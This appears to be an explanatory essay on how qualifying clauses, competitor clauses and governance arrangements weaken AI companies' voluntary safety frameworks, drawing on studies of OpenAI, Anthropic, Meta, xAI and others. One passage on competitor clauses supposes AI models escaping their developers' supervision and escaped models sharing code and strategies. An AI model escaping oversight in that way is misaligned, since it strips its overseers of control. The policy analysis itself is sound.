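# How qualifying clauses shape the force of voluntary AI safety commitments

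## What is a voluntary AI safety commitment, and what does a qualifying clause do to it?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company to do something, or to refrain from something, to limit the harm its systems might cause. No law requires the company to make it. Companies have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect a model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it), to publish test results, and in some cases to stop training. Most of these promises contain qualifying clauses, which are any wording that narrows, softens, conditions or time-limits a promise, such as "where feasible" or "as appropriate".

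Voluntary AI safety commitments appear in three kinds of document. Published principles, the loosest kind, set out one company's general values and sometimes list uses it will not pursue, as Google's AI Principles did in 2018. Pledges are shared texts that many companies sign, usually at a government's invitation, such as the commitments the White House announced in 2023 and those sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. A safety framework is one company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) it counted twelve companies that had published one.

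Safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives an example: if a model proves able to help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will add security measures, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers stronger safeguards. Many frameworks also include a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are ready. One of the plainest comes from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, which must pause further development of a model if it cannot reach the security level the model requires. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine.

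"Voluntary" is now slightly imprecise, because California and the European Union have rules that refer to company frameworks, although the companies still choose most of the frameworks' wording. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with those rules, and kept its older framework as the foundation.

### The force of a commitment

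The force of a commitment is how far it constrains its maker. It depends on what conduct the promise rules out, whether outsiders can tell if the company broke it, and what consequences the company faces for breaking it. A commitment can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. For example, "We will never release a model that our internal tests show to be dangerous" rules out a good deal, but nobody outside the company sees the tests. Outsiders can easily check a promise like "We will publish a safety report every January", though it rules out almost nothing.

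In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) used a similar scheme to grade international agreements by obligation (is the rule legally binding?), precision (does it define the required conduct unambiguously?) and delegation (do third parties have authority to interpret and apply it?). These grades don't exactly measure force. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left out how demanding a rule is and whether anyone obeys it, so that they could ask afterwards whether more law-like rules are obeyed more. The scheme still helps to classify AI commitments. A purely voluntary text with no court or inspector behind it scores low on obligation and delegation whatever its contents, so its force depends almost entirely on its wording. Abbott and colleagues also observe that where institutions are weak, the actors a vague norm is meant to govern mostly interpret it themselves.

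A company that breaks such a promise mainly risks its reputation. Staff may get angry, customers may become wary, and a regulator may stop taking the company's word. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses an account of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can observe the conduct, some competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. The body can't demand justification or impose consequences for conduct that no one can observe. So a clause that makes a promise harder to check also makes it less risky for the company to break.

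### The kinds of clause

A feasibility caveat requires an act only so far as it is practicable. Under Meta's framework, for example, the company will reduce the risk from a model at the critical risk level to moderate levels "to the extent possible". Such caveats can be honest, since a company can hardly guarantee outside testing of a model's knowledge of nerve agents if no qualified tester is available. A caveat reduces what the promise rules out, but its greater effect is to make compliance harder to check, because the facts that determine feasibility (schedules, staffing, contract talks) are internal to the company.

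Discretionary wording, such as "may", "aim to" or "as appropriate", leaves the company to choose whether to act. A company that "may" notify the police keeps its word whether or not it notifies them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. It also compared two versions of the framework from xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" of certain threats, but by August the wording had changed to "may notify".

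A vague standard is a term with no stated test for when it is met. Google DeepMind will treat its safeguards as adequate once they have reduced the likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level", and as METR points out, there is no consensus on what an acceptable level of risk is. The term still rules out the most extreme conduct, but it gives outsiders no clear way to judge the rest. Vague wording can sometimes constrain more than a precise limit. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour and take "slowly" to mean ten less than usual. The instruction "drive slowly" will slow them down, but a limit of 55 will not. A precise number can also be undemanding. xAI's criterion for deploying a model includes a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, so a model that was dishonest 49 times in 100 would meet that requirement.

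A scope limit sets which models, uses or dates a promise covers, and so narrows the conduct that the promise rules out. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, and defined this as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements after training. (The policy has since been revised; METR's *Published company policies*, an index of such documents, lists version 3.1.) A scope limit need not make a promise harder to check if outsiders can tell whether it covers a given model, but the developer calculates effective compute from its own records.

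An escape clause names circumstances in which the promise stops applying. If those circumstances depend on what rival developers do, it is a competitor clause. Fortune (2025) reported one in OpenAI's revised framework, which left room for releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival laboratory had already released a similar one. The effect of an escape clause depends heavily on who decides whether the circumstances have arisen. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict some rights in an emergency, but a court supervises them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty allows a country to withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A voluntary AI commitment with no outside judge works like the test ban treaty. An escape clause permits more and also makes it easier for a company to stop keeping its promise, since the company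 can point to the text.

Amendment power is a company's right to change the text of its own commitment. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, and OpenAI calls its framework "a living document". This power makes a commitment easier to abandon, because the company can replace a promise that has become burdensome instead of breaking it. Anthropic's version 2.2 required the company to publish changes before they took effect and to log them, so Anthropic could still amend the text, but outsiders could see the changes.

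An expiry date ends the promise on a set date or when a specified event occurs, but does not weaken it before then. It is the most transparent of the clauses because everyone can read it from the start.

### One promise, clause by clause

The table builds on an invented pledge, "We will have every new model tested by outsiders before release." Each row adds one clause and keeps the clauses above it.

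| Wording | Conduct now permitted | What an outsider could still check |
|---|---|---|
| The plain pledge | A thin test, since nothing fixes its depth, but no untested release | The release date against the testers' dates |
| Scope limit: "every new model *larger than our last*" | Releasing smaller models and updates untested | The same dates, if the company publishes model sizes |
| Vague standard: "*that poses a significant risk*" | Releasing a large model untested after rating its risk below "significant" | Whether a test took place, but not whether the promise required one |
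| Feasibility caveat: "*where feasible*" | Releasing a risky model untested when testing is impracticable | Whether a test took place, but rarely whether one was possible |
| Competitor clause: "*unless a competitor has released a comparable model without such testing*" | Skipping a feasible test after a rival's release | The rival's release, though "comparable" is open to argument |
| Discretionary wording: "*we aim to*" in place of "we will" | Skipping a feasible test with no rival in sight, so long as the company was trying | How often tests happen over the years |
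| Amendment power: "*we may update this policy*" | Dropping the pledge the day before a release | The change, if someone kept the old text |
| Expiry date: "*until the end of 2027*" | Anything from 2028 on | The date |

With the qualifiers up to and including the competitor clause, an outsider could still prove that the company had broken its promise. Suppose the company describes its new model as larger than the last and significantly risky, three testing organisations announce that they are ready to start, no rival has released anything similar, and the company releases the model untested. Once "aim to" is added, those facts no longer prove a breach. An outsider would need evidence that the company was not even trying, which in practice means a leaked memo.

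How much a qualifying clause weakens a commitment depends on the other qualifiers in the sentence. Once a pledge says "aim to", a feasibility caveat weakens it almost no further, and deleting the caveat would barely strengthen it. Counting qualifiers is therefore a poor way to judge a commitment. The ranking in Abbott and colleagues is consistent with this, as it places obligations with escape clauses above merely hortatory ones, which use treaty language such as "endeavour" and "seek to promote". Contract lawyers call words that leave performance entirely up to the speaker an "illusory promise", and courts do not treat them as a promise.

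The invented pledge is close to a real one. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it "will work with third-parties" on outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities, but only if it deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Both conditions come before the "will", but a skimming reader notices the "will". To show a breach, an outsider would have to establish that OpenAI had deemed deeper testing warranted, that a tester was available, and that the work was feasible.

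### Breach, reinterpretation and withdrawal

A commitment can fail in three ways. A breach is conduct that violates the text in force at the time. Reinterpretation means reading the unchanged text so that the conduct complies. Withdrawal means deleting or weakening the text, with or without public notice.

A company can fail to honour the plain pledge of outside testing before release in three ways. It breaches the pledge if it releases a model on 1 June and the outside testers start work on 8 June. It reinterprets the pledge if it says that the June launch was a "preview" and not a release, or that contractors on its payroll count as outsiders. It withdraws the pledge if it removes the sentence from its website in May. The public gets the same untested model each time, but only the breach is recorded as a broken promise. The pledge's wording influences which of these a company chooses. Loose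 terms make reinterpretation easier, and a power to amend the pledge makes withdrawal easier. If the text is firm and includes neither, a company that wants to skip the test can only do so openly.

A company may withdraw a commitment in good faith because it has learned that the original promise was badly designed, and Stelling and colleagues allow for this. But they object that without a change log or stated reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has learned something or is just backing out. They contrast unexplained edits with version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which removed the company's unilateral pause commitments but came with a long public explanation.

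The company can also skip the test without failing under these definitions. If it announces that no tester was available and relies on a feasibility caveat that was in the commitment from the beginning, it has complied, and its explanation may even be true.

### Why a count of breaches flatters vague promises

Suppose firm A makes the plain pledge and has eight of its next ten models tested before release, while firm B makes the fully hedged pledge and has three of ten tested. Firm A has broken its pledge twice and firm B has not broken its own, so firm B ranks higher if firms are ranked by how few pledges they break.

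A high rate of compliance with treaties may only mean that states agreed to do what they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replying to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with their agreements under little enforcement and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They illustrate it with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down 75 percent, and at fifteen in a district without cuts. The mistakes are equally few, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, calls agreements that only require what states would have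 done anyway "shallow" and describes them as one way for states to keep violations rare.

An AI company has more freedom than a state to set the terms of its commitments, because it can write its safety framework without another party's consent. It can make a shallow promise, which requires little of it, but it can also hedge a promise so heavily that every requirement becomes optional and nothing it does would count as a violation.

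As a remedy, Downs and colleagues propose measuring an agreement's depth, the extent to which it requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it. They admit that any estimate will be crude, and suggest using the state of affairs at signing or the trend beforehand as a baseline. Suppose firm A had five models in ten tested before its pledge and eight in ten afterward, while firm B had three in ten tested both before and after. A's conduct improved by three models in ten, and B's did not change. If B had started from zero, its weakly worded pledge would have been accompanied by as large an improvement as A's firm one, although B's breach count would be the same as if it had started from three.

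One could also score each company's conduct against the promise without its qualifying clauses, which is roughly how a casual reader of the press release would have understood it. This is fairer to firm A but unfair to any company that really could not find a tester, so it works only with a record of why companies fell short.

All of these methods need facts about companies' conduct, and those are scarce. Bengio and colleagues report that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little, and no standardised external audits exist. Facts are also scarce for the shared pledges. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), only the White House commitment on public reporting specifies a way for the public to verify what the companies did.

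## How much do companies' own safety frameworks commit them to?

AI companies' safety frameworks are public, though little of what the companies do is visible to outsiders. Two research teams have tried to measure how much these frameworks commit the companies to. One analyzed a single framework clause by clause and concluded that it guarantees nothing. The other scored twelve frameworks against risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18 percent. Each result depends heavily on what the team counted as a commitment.

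### Sorting one framework's clauses by strength

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses affordance theory, a method borrowed from the study of physical objects. The theory describes what an object lets people do and how strongly it pushes them towards doing it. In the version the paper uses, an object can allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. For example, a car requests seat belt use if it chimes until the driver buckles up, and demands it if it will not start until then. Demands and refusals are the strongest because nobody can work around them.

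The team applied these grades to the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, looking at three decision-makers: leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. "Leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders who review test results and recommend safeguards.

Coggins and colleagues compared the risks OpenAI's framework covers with an MIT catalogue that sorts AI risks into 24 categories. The three areas OpenAI prioritises for evaluation (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself) fall within three of those categories. The team coded all of these evaluations as requests rather than demands. The coverage is narrow partly because OpenAI chose to limit the framework to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.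 OpenAI also tests its models for bias and hallucination, but outside the framework.

Under the best-known clause the team coded, OpenAI's leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", because the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has no ability to "filibuster". The team coded this as denying the advisory group any power to block a decision, which is hard to dispute. The team also coded it as allowing the chief executive to bypass risk evaluations, which goes further than the text. The clause lets leadership act without waiting for the group. Under a separate sentence, every covered model undergoes a set of automated tests before deployment, and the filibuster clause does not cancel that. A chief executive could also use the clause to stop a launch without waiting for a committee to meet.

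Under another clause, the board "may reverse a decision" where necessary. Coggins and colleagues coded this as a request for safety interventions, and they doubt that it would work. They point out that the board failed to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, to account in 2023, when it dismissed him and he returned within days. They also object that he co-leads the safety committee, but their source is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, and he left it that September. In a pause pledge, "may" leaves a company free to do nothing, but here it gives the board the power to overrule the chief executive. A search for hedging words would therefore flag the framework's main check on leadership.

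The coding is least convincing for a note in the change log. OpenAI removed the capability levels "low" and "medium" from the framework, explaining that it had not used them operationally. The team coded this as encouraging OpenAI to deploy models with medium capability for severe harm. OpenAI had released such a model, o1, but deleting an unused label looks more like allowing the practice than encouraging it. The study reports no second coder, so readers can't tell how often another person would have chosen a different grade.

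### Could any voluntary policy pass?

The finding that OpenAI's framework demands nothing has little to do with its wording. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and that the chief executive controls who carries out the evaluations and with what resources. Some of its sentences are firm. A model at the High capability level "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before deployment, and at the Critical level, the highest, the instruction is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Neither sentence appears in the team's tables of clauses, and neither could have earned the top grade, because OpenAI's leadership could ignore the document even if every "may" in it were changed to "will".

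No purely voluntary policy could contain a demand under this definition. The headline result is true, but it describes voluntary policies in general rather than OpenAI's drafting.

OpenAI's advisory group has only the powers that the company's leadership gives it, so a sentence in the framework is enough to withhold a power from the group. Binding the leadership itself would take something it cannot rewrite, such as a statute, a contract with an outside party, or a release system that needs a second person's key. The method is therefore consistent when it treats the framework as able to withhold powers but not to impose requirements.

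The lower grades are more useful for comparing policies, since the difference between a request and a permission does depend on wording. This study covers only OpenAI's framework, but a study that applied the lower grades to several frameworks could rank them by firmness.

Another objection does not depend on enforcement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the April 2025 text, criticises the safeguards sections for not stating the level of assurance OpenAI needs, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Even a reader who trusts OpenAI to keep its word cannot tell from "sufficiently minimize" what the company would have to do. This is a stronger criticism of OpenAI than the PDF argument, because OpenAI could answer it by redrafting the framework.

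### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI used a finer scale and covered more companies. They scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in high-risk industries, giving 780 scores. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention, 25 percent for a partial treatment with few details, 50 percent for a moderate one, and 100 percent for the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" gets a lower score than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others reviewed it, and the team published the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

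Anthropic ranked first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI (33), G42 (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA (16 each), and three smaller model developers, Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8). The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

In the revised 2026 version of the study, a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent.

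| Part of the framework | Median | Best single company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The combined score matters more than the median because it suggests how much further companies could go using provisions that someone in the industry has already published. It is probably a little too high, partly because taking the highest of twelve judgements on each criterion tends to select generous ones. Also, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may find it easier to publish an ambitious promise because they face less pressure to carry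 it out. But a score ten points lower would still be more than twice the median.

### Thresholds and pause pledges

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for quantifying their capability thresholds. Most relied on terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". The clearest exception is one of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI. A model crosses it if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

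The companies were vaguer still about the safeguards that should follow. None scored above 10 percent on numerical standards for deployment safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which users succeed in tricking a model into giving dangerous help. If a company announced that a model had crossed a threshold, outsiders would know that it had to respond but not how effective its safeguards had to be. A few companies defined the harm they want to prevent. xAI, for example, defined it as more than one hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But no company combined severity with a probability, so none has said whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an event would be acceptable.

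METR's finding that eight of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting development is accurate, but many of those conditions are weak. When Stelling and colleagues scored how clear and binding each company's policy on pausing was, eight companies got 25 percent or less and nobody got more than 50. Four reached 50:

- OpenAI would "halt further development" at the Critical level, but its policy does not cover withdrawing a model already in use.
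- Anthropic, in the version of its policy that it has since replaced, committed to pausing training but used weaker language about deployment.
- Meta would stop development if its mitigations failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios.
- xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

xAI's sentence contains discretionary wording, a time limit and a vague standard, and it earned the same score as OpenAI's plain "halt". The scale has no step between 25 and 50 percent or between 50 and 75, so it can hide large differences in force.

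### Who makes the final decision

Companies are much better at describing how they decide whether to release a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent on this. But most don't identify anyone who could stop the person in charge. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". At Anthropic, under the version that the team scored, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision. At Naver, the board or a risk management committee makes the final decision. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", whereas the previous version named three councils.

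The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Seven companies, OpenAI and Meta among them, also scored zero on internal audit.

These arrangements change what the firmly worded commitments mean. OpenAI writes that a highly capable model "must" have sufficient safeguards before deployment. An advisory group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, but leadership can reject its recommendation and accept the remaining risk. The commitment still rules out releasing such a model with no safeguards, but leadership, which it is supposed to constrain, largely decides what else it requires unless the board steps in.

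### What the scores do and don't measure

The two studies reached very different verdicts on the same passages. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent each for its advisory group and its board oversight, while Coggins and colleagues found that the chief executive could bypass the arrangement in both cases. These verdicts can both be right, because one team scored whether a framework describes a function that mature industries have, and the other looked at whether that function can compel anyone. Stelling's team gave OpenAI only 50 percent on a criterion closer to the second concern, whether anybody can challenge management, and cited the filibuster clause.

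Part of Anthropic's 34 percent score is credit for description, so the score does not mean that the company had bound itself to a third of what it should. Amazon, for instance, got the highest mark for security measures, 74 percent, largely for nearly three pages of detail about its infrastructure, including the encryption standards it uses. That disclosure is useful, but a company can describe its current practice without promising to continue it.

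The scores also leave out what companies actually do. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Other companies may do more than they write down. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do beyond their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

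Stelling and colleagues compare companies' frameworks with practices that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades, with accidents to learn from. They call this standard aspirational and accept that a field with a few years' experience should not be expected to meet it. The companies' low absolute scores are therefore weak evidence that they are avoiding commitment, since a company that wanted to bind itself might not know how to write the rule. Comparing the median provisions with the best in the AI industry avoids this problem.

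### When discretion is reasonable

A precise commitment is only as good as the measurement behind it. Before releasing Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested it on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts try the model on a hardened browser and operating system. If the 2025 framework had used an ExploitBench score as its threshold, it would have tied the company to a test that was no longer informative, and perhaps tempted it to ignore better evidence. OpenAI's actual wording calls for "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, which is vague but sensible in this case.

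Discretion can also lead a company to act sooner than a fixed trigger would require. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A rule that required proof would have allowed it to wait.

But uncertainty about measurement justifies only some of the discretion in these frameworks. Combined, their best provisions score 39 percent on analysing risk, where good methods may not exist yet, and 75 percent on governance, where companies can copy practices from banks and airlines. The median governance score is 20 percent, though a company can name the person who makes the final decision, appoint an internal auditor or keep a log of changes without any new science. Cohere leaves autonomous and self-replicating AI out of its framework because it considers research on the likelihood of such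 harm methodologically immature, but a company that is unsure how likely a harm is could still commit to looking for signs of it.

### Which clauses were still in force in 2026?

The twelve scores are for frameworks as they stood in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that had scored 34 percent. The team scored xAI's August 2025 text and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, both of which were more hedged than their previous versions.

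OpenAI's clauses on decision rights remained in place at least until the release of Astra. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. That appendix contains the filibuster clause, the chief executive's right to make final decisions and the board's power to reverse them. The newer document is no firmer about outside scrutiny, stating that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". In September, the company's announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

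In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its safety framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the work was under way. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level, in its case for cyberattacks. That rating triggered the framework's firmest clause, which instructs OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet "a Critical standard". The April 2025 text contains no such standard, and its detailed list of security controls applies only to the High level.

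On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical capabilities. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, but had continued some training and evaluation that met its new requirements. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It launched Astra two days later, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026). Whether this satisfied the halt clause depends on whether "might have" was enough to trigger it and on when OpenAI had specified the safeguards, and the framework leaves both points to OpenAI.

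In the April 2025 text, OpenAI had also written that "we expect to further update" the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before OpenAI published the update. OpenAI had stated only an expectation, so it did not break a promise.

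## Does a rival's conduct justify lowering one's own safeguards?

Companies other than OpenAI also have competitor clauses in their frameworks. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, openly or implicitly, to rivals' models when setting their own precautions, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 Centre for the Governance of AI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues.

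Competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, which is how much a model changes total risk relative to a baseline. It is often sensible to use a world without AI models, or the company's own previous model, as the baseline. In a competitor clause, the baseline is a world that already contains a rival's less protected model, so a company's own carelessness appears to add less risk when the rival behaves worse.

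### How the clause spread

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, made an exception only for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone intervened. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By April 2025, five other companies had followed.

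| Company and date | Conduct by a rival that matters | Conditions on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Consults government authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Passing a capability threshold, or nearing it, without equivalent safeguards, and so posing a serious risk | Acknowledges the overall risk from AI and makes the case for regulation to the US government |
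| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not adopting similar protocols | None in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | Offering a model that makes the same harm possible | None, since the comparison is part of the threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developing or releasing a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Confirms the facts rigorously, does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and shares evidence of that |

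OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding. It has to announce the change, so quietly relaxing its safeguards because of a rival would be a breach. It also has to stay more protective than the rival, but the requirement sets no margin, so almost any safeguards would meet it if the rival had none. Anthropic's 2024 clause did not require it to stay more protective than the rival.

Meta's version is the least visible because nobody has to decide to lower a safeguard. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model is essential to the harm, so on a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition. Microsoft and Amazon, also in February 2025, wrote that they measure a model's danger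 against other available tools, which could include rivals' models.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind deleted its sentence about similar protocols but kept a provision that lets it adjust its recommended security levels if a model is not "meaningfully different" from publicly available ones with weaker security.

### Three premises and the objections to them

The intuition behind these clauses is reasonable. If a terrorist can get the same help from another company's chatbot, a filter costs money and prevents nothing. But the argument needs three premises:

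1. The rival's model is as capable of the harm as one's own.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker.
3. Lowering one's own safeguards would add little to the total risk.

Companies struggle to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold that requires stricter safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with such safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A company may know only what a rival has published about its model, which can exaggerate performance. OpenAI says it will lower its safeguards only if it can "rigorously confirm" the situation. That may be feasible for publicly available models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. But OpenAI's clause also covers unreleased models, which are much harder for an outside company to assess.

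Safeguards are even harder to compare. Testers can see what a model refuses to answer, but they may not see precautions a company took before release, and companies keep some measures secret for security reasons. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of judging their own safeguards, and that competitive pressure may bias them against a rival's safeguards. OpenAI promises to share information showing that it remains the more protective of the two. That promise addresses the problem, although OpenAI could hardly publish instructions for defeating a competitor's safeguards.

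Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, it holds only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. An attacker may know only the more famous model, and two models with different strengths can be more useful together. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or encouraging suicide, the premise mostly fails because the harm grows with the number of users, and a second careless company exposes its own customers as well.

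The companies offer little more than assurances on this point. Anthropic called the added risk "small", and OpenAI says it would not "meaningfully" increase the total risk, but neither company defined its term.

### How small risks add up

The third premise is weakest for loss of control, in which a model escapes its developer's supervision. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1 percent chance of escaping and note that a second such model could double the probability. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n models escapes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1.99 percent for two models and about 9.6 percent for ten. The tenth model adds about 0.9 percentage points. Its developer could honestly call that small, but it is nearly as much as the first model added.

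Suppose that good safeguards cut the risk from each model to 0.1 percent, and that nine developers in ten use them. The total risk is about 1.9 percent, more than half of it from the one careless developer. If the other nine rely on competitor clauses to lower their safeguards to that developer's standard, the total rises to 9.6 percent. Each of the nine can still truthfully report that it added less than one percentage point.

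The result depends heavily on whether the models' risks are independent. If a disaster requires only one unprotected model, and every attacker already knows where to find it, ten unprotected models carry the same 1 percent risk as one. Models built in similar ways might also fail in the same circumstances, which would keep the total below 9.6 percent. Escaped models could raise the total if, as Williams and colleagues suggest, they exchanged code and strategies.

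A competitor clause is easiest to defend for misuse when anyone can already download an equally capable model without safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow roughly this. According to Williams and colleagues, a company may compare its security risks with those of openly available models, but it is less clear whether the company may do the same for safety risks.

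### When rivals respond to each other

A competitor clause treats a rival's conduct as independent of the company's own, but rivals may have competitor clauses too. Once company A lowers its safeguards, company B can cite that to justify lowering its own. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden version of this process, in which one defector sets off a race to the bottom, and a gradual one, in which many small reductions accumulate unnoticed. OpenAI's floor helps a little, because two companies that each had to stay more protective than the other could not undercut each other, though both could lower their safeguards towards a third company's level.

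A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, whereas a competitor clause uses a less careful developer as its baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find a partial precedent in biosecurity, where an extra laboratory working on a virus that others already hold may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

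Courts, too, may reject the argument that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have fallen ill without its asbestos, but some courts would hold all five liable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers a broader defence of paying attention to rivals, based on a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a better argument for not pausing than for lowering safeguards, because a company can filter out questions about nerve agents and still compete.

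It also understates how far a leading company influences its rivals' speed. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that the company's example draws rivals towards better safety practices as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts both effects but considers the trade a bad one, because he thinks that even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate.

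### Has any company used a competitor clause?

A formal invocation of such a clause would be easy to see at OpenAI, which has to announce it, but nearly invisible at Meta. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it justified the release by saying its own safeguards were sufficient and did not rely on a rival's weaker ones.

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones do not, "has not yet arisen". This suggests it had not invoked its 2024 clause before replacing it in February 2026. The evidence is indirect because the clause could be invoked if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, even if no developer had paused.

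A company that builds a comparison with rivals' models into its risk thresholds may not need to invoke a separate clause to lower its safeguards. Its staff can rate a model as less dangerous because similar models are already available, and outsiders see only the rating.

### The clause in reverse

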